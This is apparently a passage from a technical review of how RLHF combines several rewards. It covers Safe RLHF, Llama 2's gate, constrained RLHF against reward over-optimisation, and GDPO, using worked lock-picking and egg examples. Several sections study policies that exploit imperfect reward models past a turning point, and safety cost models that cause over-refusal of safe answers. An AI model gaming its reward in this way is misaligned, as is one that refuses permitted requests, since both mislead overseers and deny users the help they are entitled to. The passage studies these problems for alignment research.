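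|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 2.78 | −1.33 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 1.56 | −0.41 |
| 1.235 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.57 | −0.74 | 1.21 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | −1.98 | 1.99 |

The last two columns trace a Pareto front, the set of policies for which any gain on one aim means a loss on the other. Every optimum of a weighted sum with positive weights lies on this front, because a policy that was better on one aim and no worse on the other would have a higher weighted sum. When training also penalises drift from the reference, this is guaranteed only among policies that drift no further than the optimum does.

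This front is based on the reward models' scores, so errors in those scores can put a policy on it that people would not choose. It also describes only averages. With v = 1.235, average harmlessness is exactly acceptable, but the policy gives the full guide 40 percent of the time and makes up for it partly by refusing. A weighted sum gives the same score to a policy that always gives middling answers and one that alternates between dangerous and useless answers if their averages match.

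Dai and colleagues ran such a sweep on a real model. They subtracted a harmfulness score from the helpfulness score with seven different weights and had GPT-4 compare each trained policy with the original model. Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 mainly made the policies more helpful but less harmless, and weights of 5, 10 and 100 did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced policies, but these improved less than the policy trained with Dai and colleagues' own method.

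Testing seven weights may not be enough to find the best one. In the lock example, the overview has the highest weighted sum only when v is between 1.25 and 1.67. At v = 1 the full guide scores highest, and at v = 2 the refusal does, so the overview would not score highest at any of the seven weights Dai and colleagues tested. Testing more weights between 1 and 2 would have made their comparison stronger, though each extra weight requires a full training run.

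### Llama 2's gate

Meta used neither a sum nor an average for Llama 2. In the PPO stage of training, each answer's reward came from only one of the two models:

score = safety score, if the prompt is flagged or the safety score is below 0.15
score = helpfulness score, otherwise

Meta had flagged the prompts in its dataset that might lead to unsafe answers. The scores in this rule lie between 0 and 1 because Meta first passed them through the sigmoid function. After choosing a score, Meta reversed the sigmoid with the logit function, log(p/(1 − p)), and whitened the results (rescaled them to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1). Whitening made training more stable and kept the reward in proportion to the penalty for drift.

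On Meta's safety test set, the threshold of 0.15 had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55. This means that 89 percent of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but 45 percent of the unsafe answers scored above it. The gate therefore rarely penalised a safe answer, but the flags had to catch many of the unsafe answers it missed.

In the lock example, the full guide has a harmlessness score of −1.5, which the sigmoid turns into 0.18, just above the threshold. If the prompt is not flagged, the guide gets its full helpfulness score of 3 and beats both other answers. If the prompt is flagged, only the harmlessness score counts, and the refusal wins. The overview doesn't come first in either case.

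The gate stops helpfulness from making up for a very low safety score, but it makes the reward drop abruptly at the threshold. If the guide's harmlessness score fell from −1.5 to −1.8, its reward before whitening would drop from 3 to −1.8. Above the threshold, further improvements in safety do not increase the reward on an unflagged prompt.

The rule can also rank an unsafe answer above a safe one, because it compares a harmlessness score for one answer with a helpfulness score for another. The guide with a harmlessness score of −1.8 would get that score as its reward, while the refusal would get its helpfulness score of −2. Whitening doesn't change this order.

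Human evaluators compared the largest Llama 2 chat model with ChatGPT on about 4,000 helpfulness prompts. They preferred Llama 2 for 36 percent of the prompts and judged 31.5 percent to be ties. When GPT-4 judged a set of helpfulness and safety prompts, the latest Llama 2 version won more than 60 percent of the time. Llama 2 went through five rounds of training, most of which used best-of-n sampling and fine-tuning instead of PPO, so these results are weak evidence of the gate's own effect.

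### Scoring the chance that an answer is good on both counts

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from the developer's goal, which is a policy whose answers are good on every aim. They call an answer good on an aim if a labeller would prefer it to a chosen reference answer.

Take a single aim first. If r is the answer's score and r₀ is the reference answer's score, the Bradley–Terry model gives

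P(good) = σ(r − r₀)

Now imagine sampling from the reference policy π₀ and keeping only good answers. By Bayes' rule, the resulting distribution is proportional to π₀(y) × P(good | y). Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift leads to a policy proportional to π₀(y) × exp(reward/β). With β = 1, the two match if the reward is

log P(good) = log σ(r − r₀)

Other values of β raise the probability to the power 1/β, so a smaller β favours good answers more strongly.

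With two aims, Wang and colleagues assume that, for a given prompt and answer, judgments on one aim are independent of judgments on the other. The probability of being good on both is then the product of the separate probabilities, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

reward = log σ(r₁ − r₁₀) + log σ(r₂ − r₂₀)

where r₁₀ and r₂₀ are the reference values. If zero is the reference value for both aims in the lock example, the scores are already centred.

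| Answer | Centred scores | Plain sum | P(good on both) | Transformed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full guide | 3, −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.95 × 0.18 = 0.17 | −1.75 |
| Overview | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.62 × 0.62 = 0.39 | −0.95 |
| Refusal | −2, 2 | 0 | 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.10 | −2.25 |

The plain sum favours the full guide over the overview by 0.5, while the transformed sum favours the overview by 0.80. With β = 1 and the same reference policy as before, the policy gives the overview 58 percent of the time. A weighted sum with helpfulness at weight 1 never brings it above 42 percent, whatever the weight on harmlessness. (Scaling up both weights could do so, but the policy would drift further.)

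The difference arises because the slope of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), which is close to 1 for scores far below the reference and close to 0 for scores far above it. For the full guide, a small gain in harmlessness raises the combined reward about 17 times as much as an equal gain in helpfulness. The transformation therefore gives more weight, for each answer, to whichever score is lower relative to its reference. When both scores are far below their references, both slopes are near 1 and the rule behaves like a plain sum.

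The reference values replace the weights. If the reference value for helpfulness is low, most answers already exceed it, so training concentrates on harmlessness. Each prompt has its own reference value, so subtracting it also removes the constant that the Bradley–Terry loss leaves undetermined. Wang and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately on helpfulness alone. Applying log σ without subtracting the reference value gave worse results than the raw reward, and subtracting the reference value without applying log σ made no difference.

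For the experiments on both helpfulness and harmlessness, they trained two reward models with 220 million parameters on Anthropic's comparisons. They counted a trained policy's answer as a win if it beat the original policy's median answer on both aims, according to a larger reward model. As a baseline, they tried nine pairs of weights for the raw rewards and kept the best.

The transformed sum won more often than this baseline both with best-of-n sampling and with PPO. It was already ahead at low KL divergences, where over-optimisation is mild, so its advantage there probably came from balancing the aims better. At high divergences the baseline's win rate fell and the gap became very large. The policies trained on transformed rewards also scored more evenly on the two aims.

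The comparison favours the transformed sum in one respect, because a win requires success on both aims, which the transformation was designed to maximise. A developer willing to give up some harmlessness for a lot of helpfulness would score the policies differently. The larger reward model was also trained on the same human comparisons as the smaller ones, so it may share their errors.

The independence assumption can fail too. Suppose half of the labellers think the overview is both useful and harmless, while the other half think it is dangerous and therefore useless. The chance of approval is 50 percent for each aim and also for both together, but the formula gives 25 percent for both. Two separate reward models contain no information about how often the same labeller approves on both counts, so some assumption is unavoidable.

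### Safe RLHF: a weight that adjusts itself

Dai and colleagues treat harm as a limit to respect. Their cost model gives each answer a score for harmfulness, so a higher cost is worse. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model couldn't enforce a limit because its zero point is arbitrary, so they added the safety labels to the loss. For each pair, training minimises

−log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂)

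where C₁ is the cost of the answer that annotators ranked as more harmful and C₂ is the cost of the other. Each s is +1 if annotators labelled that answer harmful and −1 if they labelled it safe. The first term is the usual comparison. The other two compare each answer with an imaginary one on the border between safe and harmful, whose cost is zero. A positive cost therefore means "probably harmful" for every prompt.

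Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues found this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ 0

Here J_R is the policy's average helpfulness reward and J_C is its average cost plus a constant d, which sets how strict the limit is.

A Lagrange multiplier turns this into a problem without a separate constraint. Consider the expression

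J_R − λJ_C, with λ ≥ 0

and suppose that an opponent picks λ to make it as small as possible. If the policy meets the limit, J_C is zero or negative, so the opponent does best with λ = 0 and the expression equals J_R. If the policy breaks the limit, the opponent can make the expression as low as they like by raising λ. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest J_R among those that meet the limit.

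Training alternates between the two sides. With λ fixed, PPO improves the policy on helpfulness minus λ times the cost, which is an ordinary weighted sum. Then Dai and colleagues update the multiplier:

log(new λ) = log λ + αλJ_C

where α is a small step size. While the policy breaks the limit, J_C is positive and the weight on harm rises. Once the policy is safely inside the limit, J_C is negative and the weight falls again. With λ = 1, α = 0.04 and J_C = 2, one update raises λ to 1.08.

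In the lock example, let the cost be the negative of the harmlessness score, and let d be zero. At λ = 1, the optimal policy's average cost is 0.41, which is above d, so λ rises. At λ = 2, the average cost is −1.21, which is below d, so λ falls. The average cost equals d at λ = 1.235. The developer chooses d, the average amount of harm allowed, and training finds λ, the exchange rate between harm and helpfulness.

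In practice, Dai and colleagues also divide the combined objective by 1 + λ, so that the weights on helpfulness and harm always add up to one. As λ rises, weight shifts from helpfulness to harmlessness, while the penalty for drift keeps the same strength.

They applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, in three rounds. In each round, they collected new comparisons and trained new reward and cost models. From the second round on, they also added prompts from their own red-teaming. The table shows how far the final model, Beaver-v3, was ahead of Alpaca-7B.

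| Measure | GPT-4 as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +245 Elo | +364 Elo |
| Harmlessness | +268 Elo | +238 Elo |

On the usual Elo scale, these gaps correspond to win rates of 80 to 89 percent. Annotators labelled 53.08 percent of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts as harmful, but only 2.45 percent of Beaver-v3's. Much of this gain may come from the fresh data and the red-teaming, which would also help other ways of combining the rewards.

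In the first round, training with PPO on annotators' single overall preference for each pair improved helpfulness notably, but it improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. Safe RLHF also did much better on harmlessness in that round than a version that used a plain safety classifier's output as the cost. This suggests that ranking harmful answers by degree gives the policy useful guidance that a yes-or-no label doesn't.

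### A limit that holds only on average

A low average cost doesn't rule out harmful answers. The balanced policy in the lock example meets its limit exactly, yet it gives the full guide 40 percent of the time, because each refusal, at a cost of −2, offsets more than one full guide, at a cost of 1.5. A policy could similarly offset dangerous answers to some prompts with very cautious answers to others.

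A stricter limit helps, but it also leads to more refusals. If average harmlessness had to be 1 instead of 0, the guide's share would drop from 40 to 12 percent, but the refusal's would rise from 20 to 49 percent. Dai and colleagues tightened their limit from an average cost of 0 in the first round to −3 in the second and third.

Even the average is only an estimate from a limited number of sampled answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and proposes constraints that hold with high confidence.

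Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the policy exceeds the limit. Training maximises

J_R − λ × max(J_C, 0)

A large λ keeps the excess small. Breaking the limit can raise a policy's reward by at most the reward's full range, and the penalty is λ for each unit over the limit, so the best policy's excess can't be larger than that range divided by λ. Pandit and colleagues prove a bound of this kind, though in practice they chose a moderate λ by experiment.

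They acknowledge that the penalty still depends on the average cost. In the lock example, any λ above 1.235 leads to the same policy as the adaptive multiplier, which gives the full guide 40 percent of the time. They explain that a limit on every answer would make the optimisation brittle, because it would depend on the worst answer the policy could give.

Pandit and colleagues also criticise Safe RLHF's cost model. They argue that k answers to a prompt produce k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels and cause the model to give a safe answer a positive cost. However, the loss that Dai and colleagues published includes two label terms for every comparison, so the labels' total weight grows at the same rate as that of the comparisons. The argument would apply only if the loss counted each label once.

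Pandit and colleagues' measurements are more convincing than this argument. They generated 1,000 answers with a Safe RLHF model and classified them with both Safe RLHF's cost model and their own, which they had trained on 2,500 labelled answers. Safe RLHF's cost model marked only 94 answers as safe, and human experts judged 86 of those to be safe. Pandit and colleagues' model marked 786 as safe, and the experts judged 714 of those to be safe. Safe RLHF's cost model had therefore rejected at least 628 answers that the experts considered safe. For example, it scored a reply telling a novelist to call a locksmith as unsafe, apparently because the reply mentioned lock-picking.

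This is much worse than the accuracy of about 85 percent or more that Dai and colleagues reported for classifying safety. They tested their cost models on data similar to their training data, while Pandit and colleagues deliberately included safe answers that contained alarming words.

In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, the new policy had a win rate of 54 percent against Safe RLHF for helpfulness and 59 percent for harmlessness, with ties counting as half a win. The advantage looked much larger on 120 jailbreak prompts, which are written to get round a model's safety training, with 106 safe answers from the new policy and 22 from Safe RLHF. But Pandit and colleagues judged these answers with their own cost model, which had also supplied the training signal. The experiments changed the cost model and the penalty together, so they don't show how much the fixed penalty contributed.

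### Training that oscillates

The multiplier λ can overshoot. It keeps rising while the policy exceeds the limit, so by the time the policy is safe, λ may be high enough to make the policy refuse too much. λ then falls, and the policy may become too permissive again.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, use a simple problem to explain this behaviour. In its smallest version, one player chooses x to maximise the product xy, and another chooses y to minimise it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both take small steps in the direction that helps them, the updates are

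new x = x + αy
new y = y − αx

Squaring and adding these gives

(new x)² + (new y)² = (1 + α²)(x² + y²)

so each step takes the players slightly further from the solution as they circle round it. With α = 0.1, they are 64 percent further away after 100 steps. With small enough steps, the average of all their positions does approach the solution, but a developer deploys the last policy, and averaging many versions of a large network is not practical.

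The penalty for drift makes real training more stable than this example. In the lock example, λ would settle at 1.235 if the policy fully adapted between small updates of λ. But training a language model close to its optimum before every update of λ takes a lot of computation, and Safe RLHF updates the policy and λ together. Li and colleagues point out that the usual proofs of convergence don't cover this case, because the objective is linear in λ even with the penalty.

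The proposed remedy is an optimistic method, which updates the policy and the multiplier using a prediction of each other's next value. It first computes provisional values for both. It then goes back to the starting point and makes the real update to each, using the provisional value of the other. For the product xy with α = 0.1, updates of this kind bring x and y about 40 percent closer to the solution after 100 steps.

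Li and colleagues prove that the last policy converges to the optimum if training can set the probability of every answer directly. For a neural network, which can't represent every distribution, they prove only that it ends up near the optimum, at a distance that depends on the network's limitations and on errors in estimating the rewards. They also take the reward models' scores as given, so a stable multiplier would enforce a faulty cost model's limit as reliably as a good one's.

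*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) avoids fitting reward models. Its two algorithms work directly from human preferences and are proven to converge for conversations of varying length. Such methods may have to try out slightly altered policies on people to learn which changes they prefer, and some of those policies could be harmful even if the final one is not. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) addresses this with an algorithm that guarantees, with high probability, that every policy used during training meets all the harmlessness limits.

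## Keeping each reward within the range where it can be trusted

Safe RLHF limits one score, harm, but lets training push the other, helpfulness, as high as it can. If both come from imperfect reward models, both have turning points, past which a higher score goes with worse responses. Stopping early helps less than it does with a single reward, because the rewards may pass their turning points at different times and stopping ends training on all of them. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, instead give each reward its own target and adjust the weights during training to hold it there. To their knowledge, theirs is the first study of over-optimisation in composite rewards, which combine several scores.

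### A dialogue task with two simple rewards

The policy was GPT-2. It read a snippet of an everyday conversation from DailyDialog, a collection of transcripts, and wrote the next utterance. The dataset had about 35,000 utterances for training and 3,000 for testing.

One reward was METEOR, a measure from machine translation. It compares the policy's words and phrasing with what the person in the transcript said next, and gives credit for synonyms. The other reward was for matching the person's intent. A classifier built on the language model RoBERTa sorted utterances into categories such as questions and statements that inform. The policy got 1 if its utterance fell into the same category as the person's and 0 otherwise, so an average of 0.48 means the categories matched 48 percent of the time.

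Moskovitz and colleagues used a formula as the gold reward. Half of this evaluation score is the average of three other measures of overlap with the person's words (BLEU, SacreBLEU and ROUGE-2). The other half is the average of three measures of diversity, one of which is the length of the longest reply. They chose these measures so that optimising either reward too far would lower the score, and they say they were not trying to model human preferences.

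### Turning points found alone and together

The researchers first trained ten policies with PPO and no penalty for drift, five on METEOR alone and five on intent alone. In both groups the evaluation score rose and then fell, so each reward had a turning point.

They then looked for the best combination of the two rewards, using the METEOR, intent and evaluation scores they had recorded at about 20 stages of each run. They fitted a degree-10 polynomial surface to predict the evaluation score from the two rewards, and hid the parts with little data. In the remaining area, the predicted score was highest at 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR.

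This point differs from the two turning points found separately, which the paper marks as lines on a graph without stating their values. The single-reward runs covered intent scores from about 0.44 to 0.50 and METEOR scores from about 0.18 to 0.23, so the difference was a few hundredths at most.

The joint point is uncertain. A full polynomial of degree 10 in two variables has 66 coefficients, which is a lot to fit to about 200 measurements. No run tried to raise both rewards, and none reached the predicted peak. When the researchers used only five measurements per run, the peak stayed in the same region of the graph. But this check isn't very reassuring, because 50 measurements can't determine 66 coefficients.

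### Why a turning point can move

Moskovitz and colleagues attribute the shift to correlation between the rewards. A small example shows how this could work. Let x and y be the amounts by which two rewards exceed their averages under the reference policy, and suppose that true quality changes by

2x + 2y − x² − y²

The best combination is x = y = 1, where quality has risen by 2. Now suppose that a developer trains on x alone, and that y changes by ρ for each unit of x. Putting y = ρx into the formula and setting the slope to zero gives a turning point at

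x = (1 + ρ)/(1 + ρ²)

By symmetry, training on y alone gives the same value. The last column of the table shows the gain in quality if the developer then uses these separate turning points as targets for both rewards.

| Change in y per unit of x (ρ) | Turning point found alone | Quality gain with both rewards at that level |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.4 | 1.28 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.92 |
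| 1 | 1.0 | 2.00 |

With ρ = 0.5, y has only reached 0.5 when x reaches its best level of 1. Raising x further still improves quality because y rises too, so the turning point for x appears to be above 1. With ρ = −0.5, every gain in x lowers y, and quality starts to fall well before x reaches 1. A developer who measures the turning points one at a time can therefore set the targets too high or too low.

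This can also happen without correlation. Suppose one reward favours detail and the other reassurance. Raising one has no effect on the other, but both make answers longer, and readers lose patience with the total length. Subtracting xy from the formula could represent this. Each reward alone would still have its turning point at 1, but the best joint level would be ⅔ for each. Setting both to 1 would give a gain of 1, the same as training on either reward alone, while setting both to ⅔ would give 1.33.

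The dialogue experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it used only one pair of rewards and did not vary the correlation between them. It is good evidence that developers should look for turning points jointly, but weaker evidence about why the turning points move.

### Weights that can turn negative

Once the targets are known, the method that worked best looks for the policy that drifts least while meeting them exactly:

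minimise KL(π, π₀) subject to average rᵢ = θᵢ for every reward i

where θᵢ is the target for reward rᵢ. As in Safe RLHF, Lagrange multipliers turn the conditions into adjustable weights. Training maximises

−KL(π, π₀) + ξ₁ × (average r₁ − θ₁) + ξ₂ × (average r₂ − θ₂)

and each weight ξ rises while its reward is below the target and falls while it is above. Safe RLHF's multiplier can't go below zero, because its limit applies in only one direction. Here a reward can miss its target in either direction, so its weight can turn negative. Training then penalises the policy for scoring highly and pulls the reward back.

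For fixed values of ξ, this is the familiar weighted sum with β = 1. The targets determine both the balance between the rewards and the total pressure, so the developer doesn't choose either.

The egg prompt shows what a negative weight can do. The reference policy gives the short answer A, the better answer B and the padded, friendly answer C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Its average scores are 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.1 for tone. Suppose the developer wants to raise average helpfulness to 0.8 and keep average tone at 0.1. The only policy that meets both targets gives A, B and C with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, which requires a weight of 0.92 on helpfulness and −1.32 on tone. The helpfulness reward pushes up both B and C, and the negative weight on tone holds C down. Training on helpfulness alone never raises the probability of B above 0.47, whatever the weight, while the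 constrained policy raises it to 0.60 with a drift of only 0.09 nats.

To get this result, the developer had to know that tone should stay at 0.1. With a tone target of 0.3 and the same helpfulness target, B's share would have dropped to 0.2, half its level before training.

In practice, Moskovitz and colleagues squeeze each multiplier between −1 and 1 with the tanh function, because unbounded multipliers made training unstable. Calling the squeezed values w₁ and w₂, the advantage that PPO uses is

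(2 − w₁ − w₂) × A_KL + w₁A₁ + w₂A₂

where A_KL is the advantage for staying close to the reference policy and A₁ and A₂ are the advantages for the two rewards. When both weights are zero, training only pulls the policy back towards the reference. If both targets are out of reach, the weights approach 1 and the term for staying close almost disappears. The policy then optimises both rewards with hardly any restraint, so a target that is too high can cause the over-optimisation it was supposed to prevent.

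### How the variants compared

The paper compares ordinary PPO with four ways of using the targets.

| Method | What training does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Maximises a fixed weighted sum and keeps drift near a set level | Worse than μ-PPO and ξ-PPO |
| PPO-SAT | Penalises the squared distance from each target, with fixed weights | Worse than μ-PPO and ξ-PPO |
| All-PPO | Maximises a weighted sum but keeps each reward at or below its target | Worse than μ-PPO and ξ-PPO, and unstable |
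| μ-PPO | Minimises drift while keeping each reward at or above its target | Close to the best, but intent rose past its target |
| ξ-PPO | Minimises drift while holding each reward exactly at its target | Slightly the best by the end |

The researchers trained each method with five random seeds. Finding the joint targets had taken ten runs, so they allowed PPO and PPO-SAT ten runs each to find good fixed weights. For PPO, the best weights were 0.5 for METEOR and 1 for intent. The differences between methods were modest, as all scores stayed between roughly 0.58 and 0.70 during training.

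All-PPO probably did badly because it maximises the same rewards that its limits hold down. In the runs shown, its multipliers and rewards oscillated more than those of the other methods. Such oscillation is worse when a target lies in the middle of a reward's range, where one would often expect a turning point.

A flaw in PPO-SAT may explain its weaker score. A single reply scores 1 if it has the right intent and 0 if it doesn't, and the penalty is the squared distance from the target. With a target of 0.48, the penalty is 0.27 for the right intent and 0.23 for the wrong one, so the method as written slightly favours the wrong intent. ξ-PPO avoids this because it compares the target with the average score over many replies. PPO-SAT's score is therefore weak evidence on whether fixed weights are worse than changing ones.

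Further runs of ξ-PPO tested different targets. Lowering them by 10 percent made the score rise faster at first but level off lower. Raising them by 10 percent led to over-optimisation, and the policy ignored the penalty for drift. This test is coarse, since 10 percent of the intent target is 0.048, which is most of the range that intent covered when the policy trained on it alone. The joint targets also worked better than the two turning points found separately, which is a more informative result.

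Fixed weights also suit only the run length a developer tuned them for. When the researchers trained PPO and ξ-PPO three times as long, with three seeds each, ξ-PPO was more stable, although one of its runs lost control of METEOR after about twice the usual training time and its evaluation score dropped.

### Searching for the targets within one run

Ten preliminary runs take a lot of compute for a large model, so Moskovitz and colleagues also tried to find the targets during a single run. They used the Nelder–Mead method, which searches for a maximum by comparing values at a few points at a time and doesn't need gradients.

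With two rewards, the search keeps three pairs of targets. ξ-PPO trains the policy to reach each pair in turn, and the search ranks the pairs by evaluation score. It replaces the worst pair by reflecting it through the midpoint of the other two. For instance, if the better pairs are (0.46, 0.20) and (0.47, 0.21) and the worst is (0.45, 0.21), the next pair to try is (0.48, 0.20). Depending on the result, the search may then try a longer step, try a shorter one, or move the other two pairs towards the best.

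Random starting pairs often combined scores that the policy couldn't produce together, such as a very high METEOR score and a very low intent score, so the researchers started near the reference policy's scores. They also abandoned any pair that the policy hadn't reached within an eighth of the run.

The single run took 256,000 steps, compared with about 1.4 million for ten preliminary runs and a final one at 128,000 steps each. The search produced a strong policy with these far fewer steps, although some runs settled on a local peak of the fitted surface instead of the highest one. Luck may have helped, since the range of achievable targets was narrow and one of the starting pairs could already have been good.

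With BLEU as a third reward, the search again beat PPO with tuned fixed weights, using a third of the total training steps. But BLEU is also one of the six measures in the evaluation score, which served as the ground truth in this test.

### A formula as the truth

The dialogue results depend heavily on the evaluation score, which may have little to do with good conversation, as the paper's sample replies show. In one transcript, a doctor tells a patient with a sore throat that they need an examination, and the patient tells the doctor to go ahead. ξ-PPO's reply in the patient's place was "What is your condition? Do you have any fever?" It scored 0.70, the highest of the six trained policies. All-PPO's reply was about the most important step of a quest and scored 0.63.

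The proxies also differ from the reward models that companies use. METEOR is a fixed formula, the intent classifier outputs only yes or no, and neither was trained on people's comparisons of answers. METEOR also resembles half of the evaluation score, because both measure overlap with the same human reply. The turning point of a reward model with 7 billion parameters could vary more between runs or depend on the kind of prompt.

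Finding the targets requires access to the ground truth during training, as Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge. A formula takes very little compute, but human judgments are expensive. Measuring a policy's win rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 comparisons, so the 200 measurements behind the fitted surface would need half a million human judgments at that precision. The search within one run would need fewer, because it only has to measure a policy when the policy has reached a new pair of targets or run out of time.

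### The same method with a learned reward model

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ξ-PPO in conditions closer to practice. Their policy was Alpaca-7B, and the gold reward came from an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3. They trained proxies of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on 30,000 comparisons that the gold model had labelled. They used a single proxy in each run, so they didn't test joint turning points.

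They found the turning point by training several policies without a penalty for drift, and took the most cautious value as the target. They also had to replace the tanh function, because their large batches left few updates in a run and tanh made the weights change too slowly. A raw multiplier of 3 gives a weight of 0.995, and the multiplier must fall to 0.55 before the weight drops to 0.5. Dai and colleagues clipped the multipliers to between −1 and 1, so that a weight at its maximum can start falling as soon as the reward passes its target.

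The method held the proxy reward near its target, but the gold reward kept changing. Training was also unstable, and answer length varied unpredictably. Dai and colleagues conclude that the proxy reward alone may not be enough to tell when over-optimisation starts.

Any method that relies on target levels has a serious problem, because policies with the same average reward can differ in quality. Safe RLHF's limit on average harm has the same problem. Requiring the least drift from the starting model narrows the choice to one policy, but a real training run may never converge to it.

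These results come from researchers who were comparing a rival method with their own, and they had to adapt the rival method to a different setting. A more carefully tuned version might do better.

### Staying where the reward model has data

Dai and colleagues limit the kinds of answers the policy may give, rather than how high a reward may go. They reason that a reward model is reliable on answers similar to those it was trained on, even if the policy has moved far from the reference policy.

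Behaviour-supported regularisation uses a reward model with two outputs. One scores the answer, as usual, and the other predicts which token would come next in the reward model's own training data. If the policy picks a token to which the second output gives a probability below 0.0001, training treats the rest of the answer as worth −15, which is lower than any score the reward model gives. Other tokens keep their usual value. "Behaviour" here means the pattern of tokens in the training data.

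To check the idea, the researchers compared the policy's answers with the initial model's answers to the same prompts. In three PPO runs, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 72 to 76 percent of pairs when the policy's answer contained only supported tokens. Agreement fell to 58 to 62 percent when the answer contained any unsupported tokens. Such answers became more common as training went on.

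With all three proxy sizes, the gold reward kept rising under the new method and ended higher than with ξ-PPO, a KL penalty or ensembles of four reward models. In a separate test, the researchers trained a reward model on a public preference dataset and used GPT-4o as the judge. By the end of training, the new method's policy won 62 percent of comparisons with the initial model, while ordinary PPO's policy won 47 percent.

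The method can't correct a bias that the reward model has learned from ordinary answers. Answer C, with its praise and padding, needs no unusual tokens, so a reward model that overrates it would still push the policy towards it. The supported tokens would also differ between reward models trained on different data. Dai and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### Aiming for the score of a human answer

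A developer may be able to set targets without measuring any turning point. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, take the target for each prompt from a demonstration, an example of a good answer. If R is the reward model's score, the policy's reward is

−(R(policy's answer) − R(demonstration))²

The highest possible reward is zero, which the policy gets when its answer scores exactly as well as the demonstration. The method needs no gold reward, but it needs a demonstration for every training prompt. The method also assumes that the reward model is reliable at the scores good answers receive, which is plausible if those answers resemble its training data.

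Averaged over answers to one prompt, the squared distance equals

(average score − target)² + variance of the scores

so the policy can't meet the target by mixing answers that are too high with answers that are too low. Suppose that B is the demonstration for the egg prompt. Alternating between A and C meets the average target of 1 exactly, but each of those answers misses by a point and gets −1, while B gets 0. ξ-PPO's targets apply only to averages over all prompts and would allow the mixture.

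Rewarding answers for matching the demonstration's score limits their quality, because an answer that is truly better and scores a point higher is penalised as much as one that scores a point lower. An equal score doesn't guarantee equal quality either, since the reward model could overrate a poor answer enough to match the demonstration's score.

In an early experiment, Rita and colleagues rewarded Llama 2 for writing Wikipedia-style text to which a frozen copy of the model assigned high probability. Maximising this score produced unnatural, repetitive text that scored even higher than human writing. When Llama 2 was instead trained to match the scores of the human demonstrations, its average score came within about 1 percent of the human level. Another model rated the naturalness of this text at 0.32, compared with 0.20 for text from Llama 2 before this training.

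For two rewards, they used summaries of Reddit posts. A learned preference model scored each summary, and a length reward subtracted one point per token. The usual weighted sum is

preference score + α × length reward

and the developer has to tune α, because too little weight allows long summaries and too much makes them uselessly short. Rita and colleagues calculated a squared distance for each reward, using the summary that annotators had preferred as the demonstration. If the demonstration has 30 tokens and a score of 2, a summary with 45 tokens and a score of 2.5 has squared distances of 225 for length and 0.25 for preference. To stop length from dominating, they whitened each of these before adding them.

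Whitening still sets weights, but automatically. The weights matter less than in an ordinary weighted sum because the demonstration reaches both targets, so a policy that matches it on both incurs no penalty under any positive weights. When turning points are measured separately, one policy may not be able to reach them all. Rita and colleagues report that the demonstrations guided the policy to the intended balance between preference and length, with no α to tune.

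## Correctness, format and length: why the weights do not act as set

Rita and colleagues rescaled each reward before adding them together, which stopped length from dominating. GRPO also rescales rewards, but it usually adds them first, so the weights a developer chooses no longer determine how much each reward counts. Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA studied this problem in *GDPO* (2026), using rewards for correctness, format and length. Simple rules determine all three rewards, for example by checking whether the final answer matches the known solution. There is therefore no reward model to exploit, but the same arithmetic applies to learned scores.

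### Adding first and rescaling afterwards

With several rewards, GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by adding up its rewards, subtracting the group's average total and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's totals.

Suppose a group has two answers, each scored by two rewards that are either 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, their average is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, which gives the same advantages. An answer that beats the other on both rewards therefore gets no more credit than one that beats it on only one.

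Liu and colleagues propose Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), which normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results. When the totals are 0 and 1, only one reward differs between the answers, and the advantages are still −0.71 and 0.71. When the totals are 0 and 2, both rewards differ and each contributes −0.71 and 0.71, so the advantages are −1.41 and 1.41. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the batch of prompts, which keeps their overall size stable as developers add rewards but preserves the difference between the two groups. Without this rescaling, some runs failed to converge.

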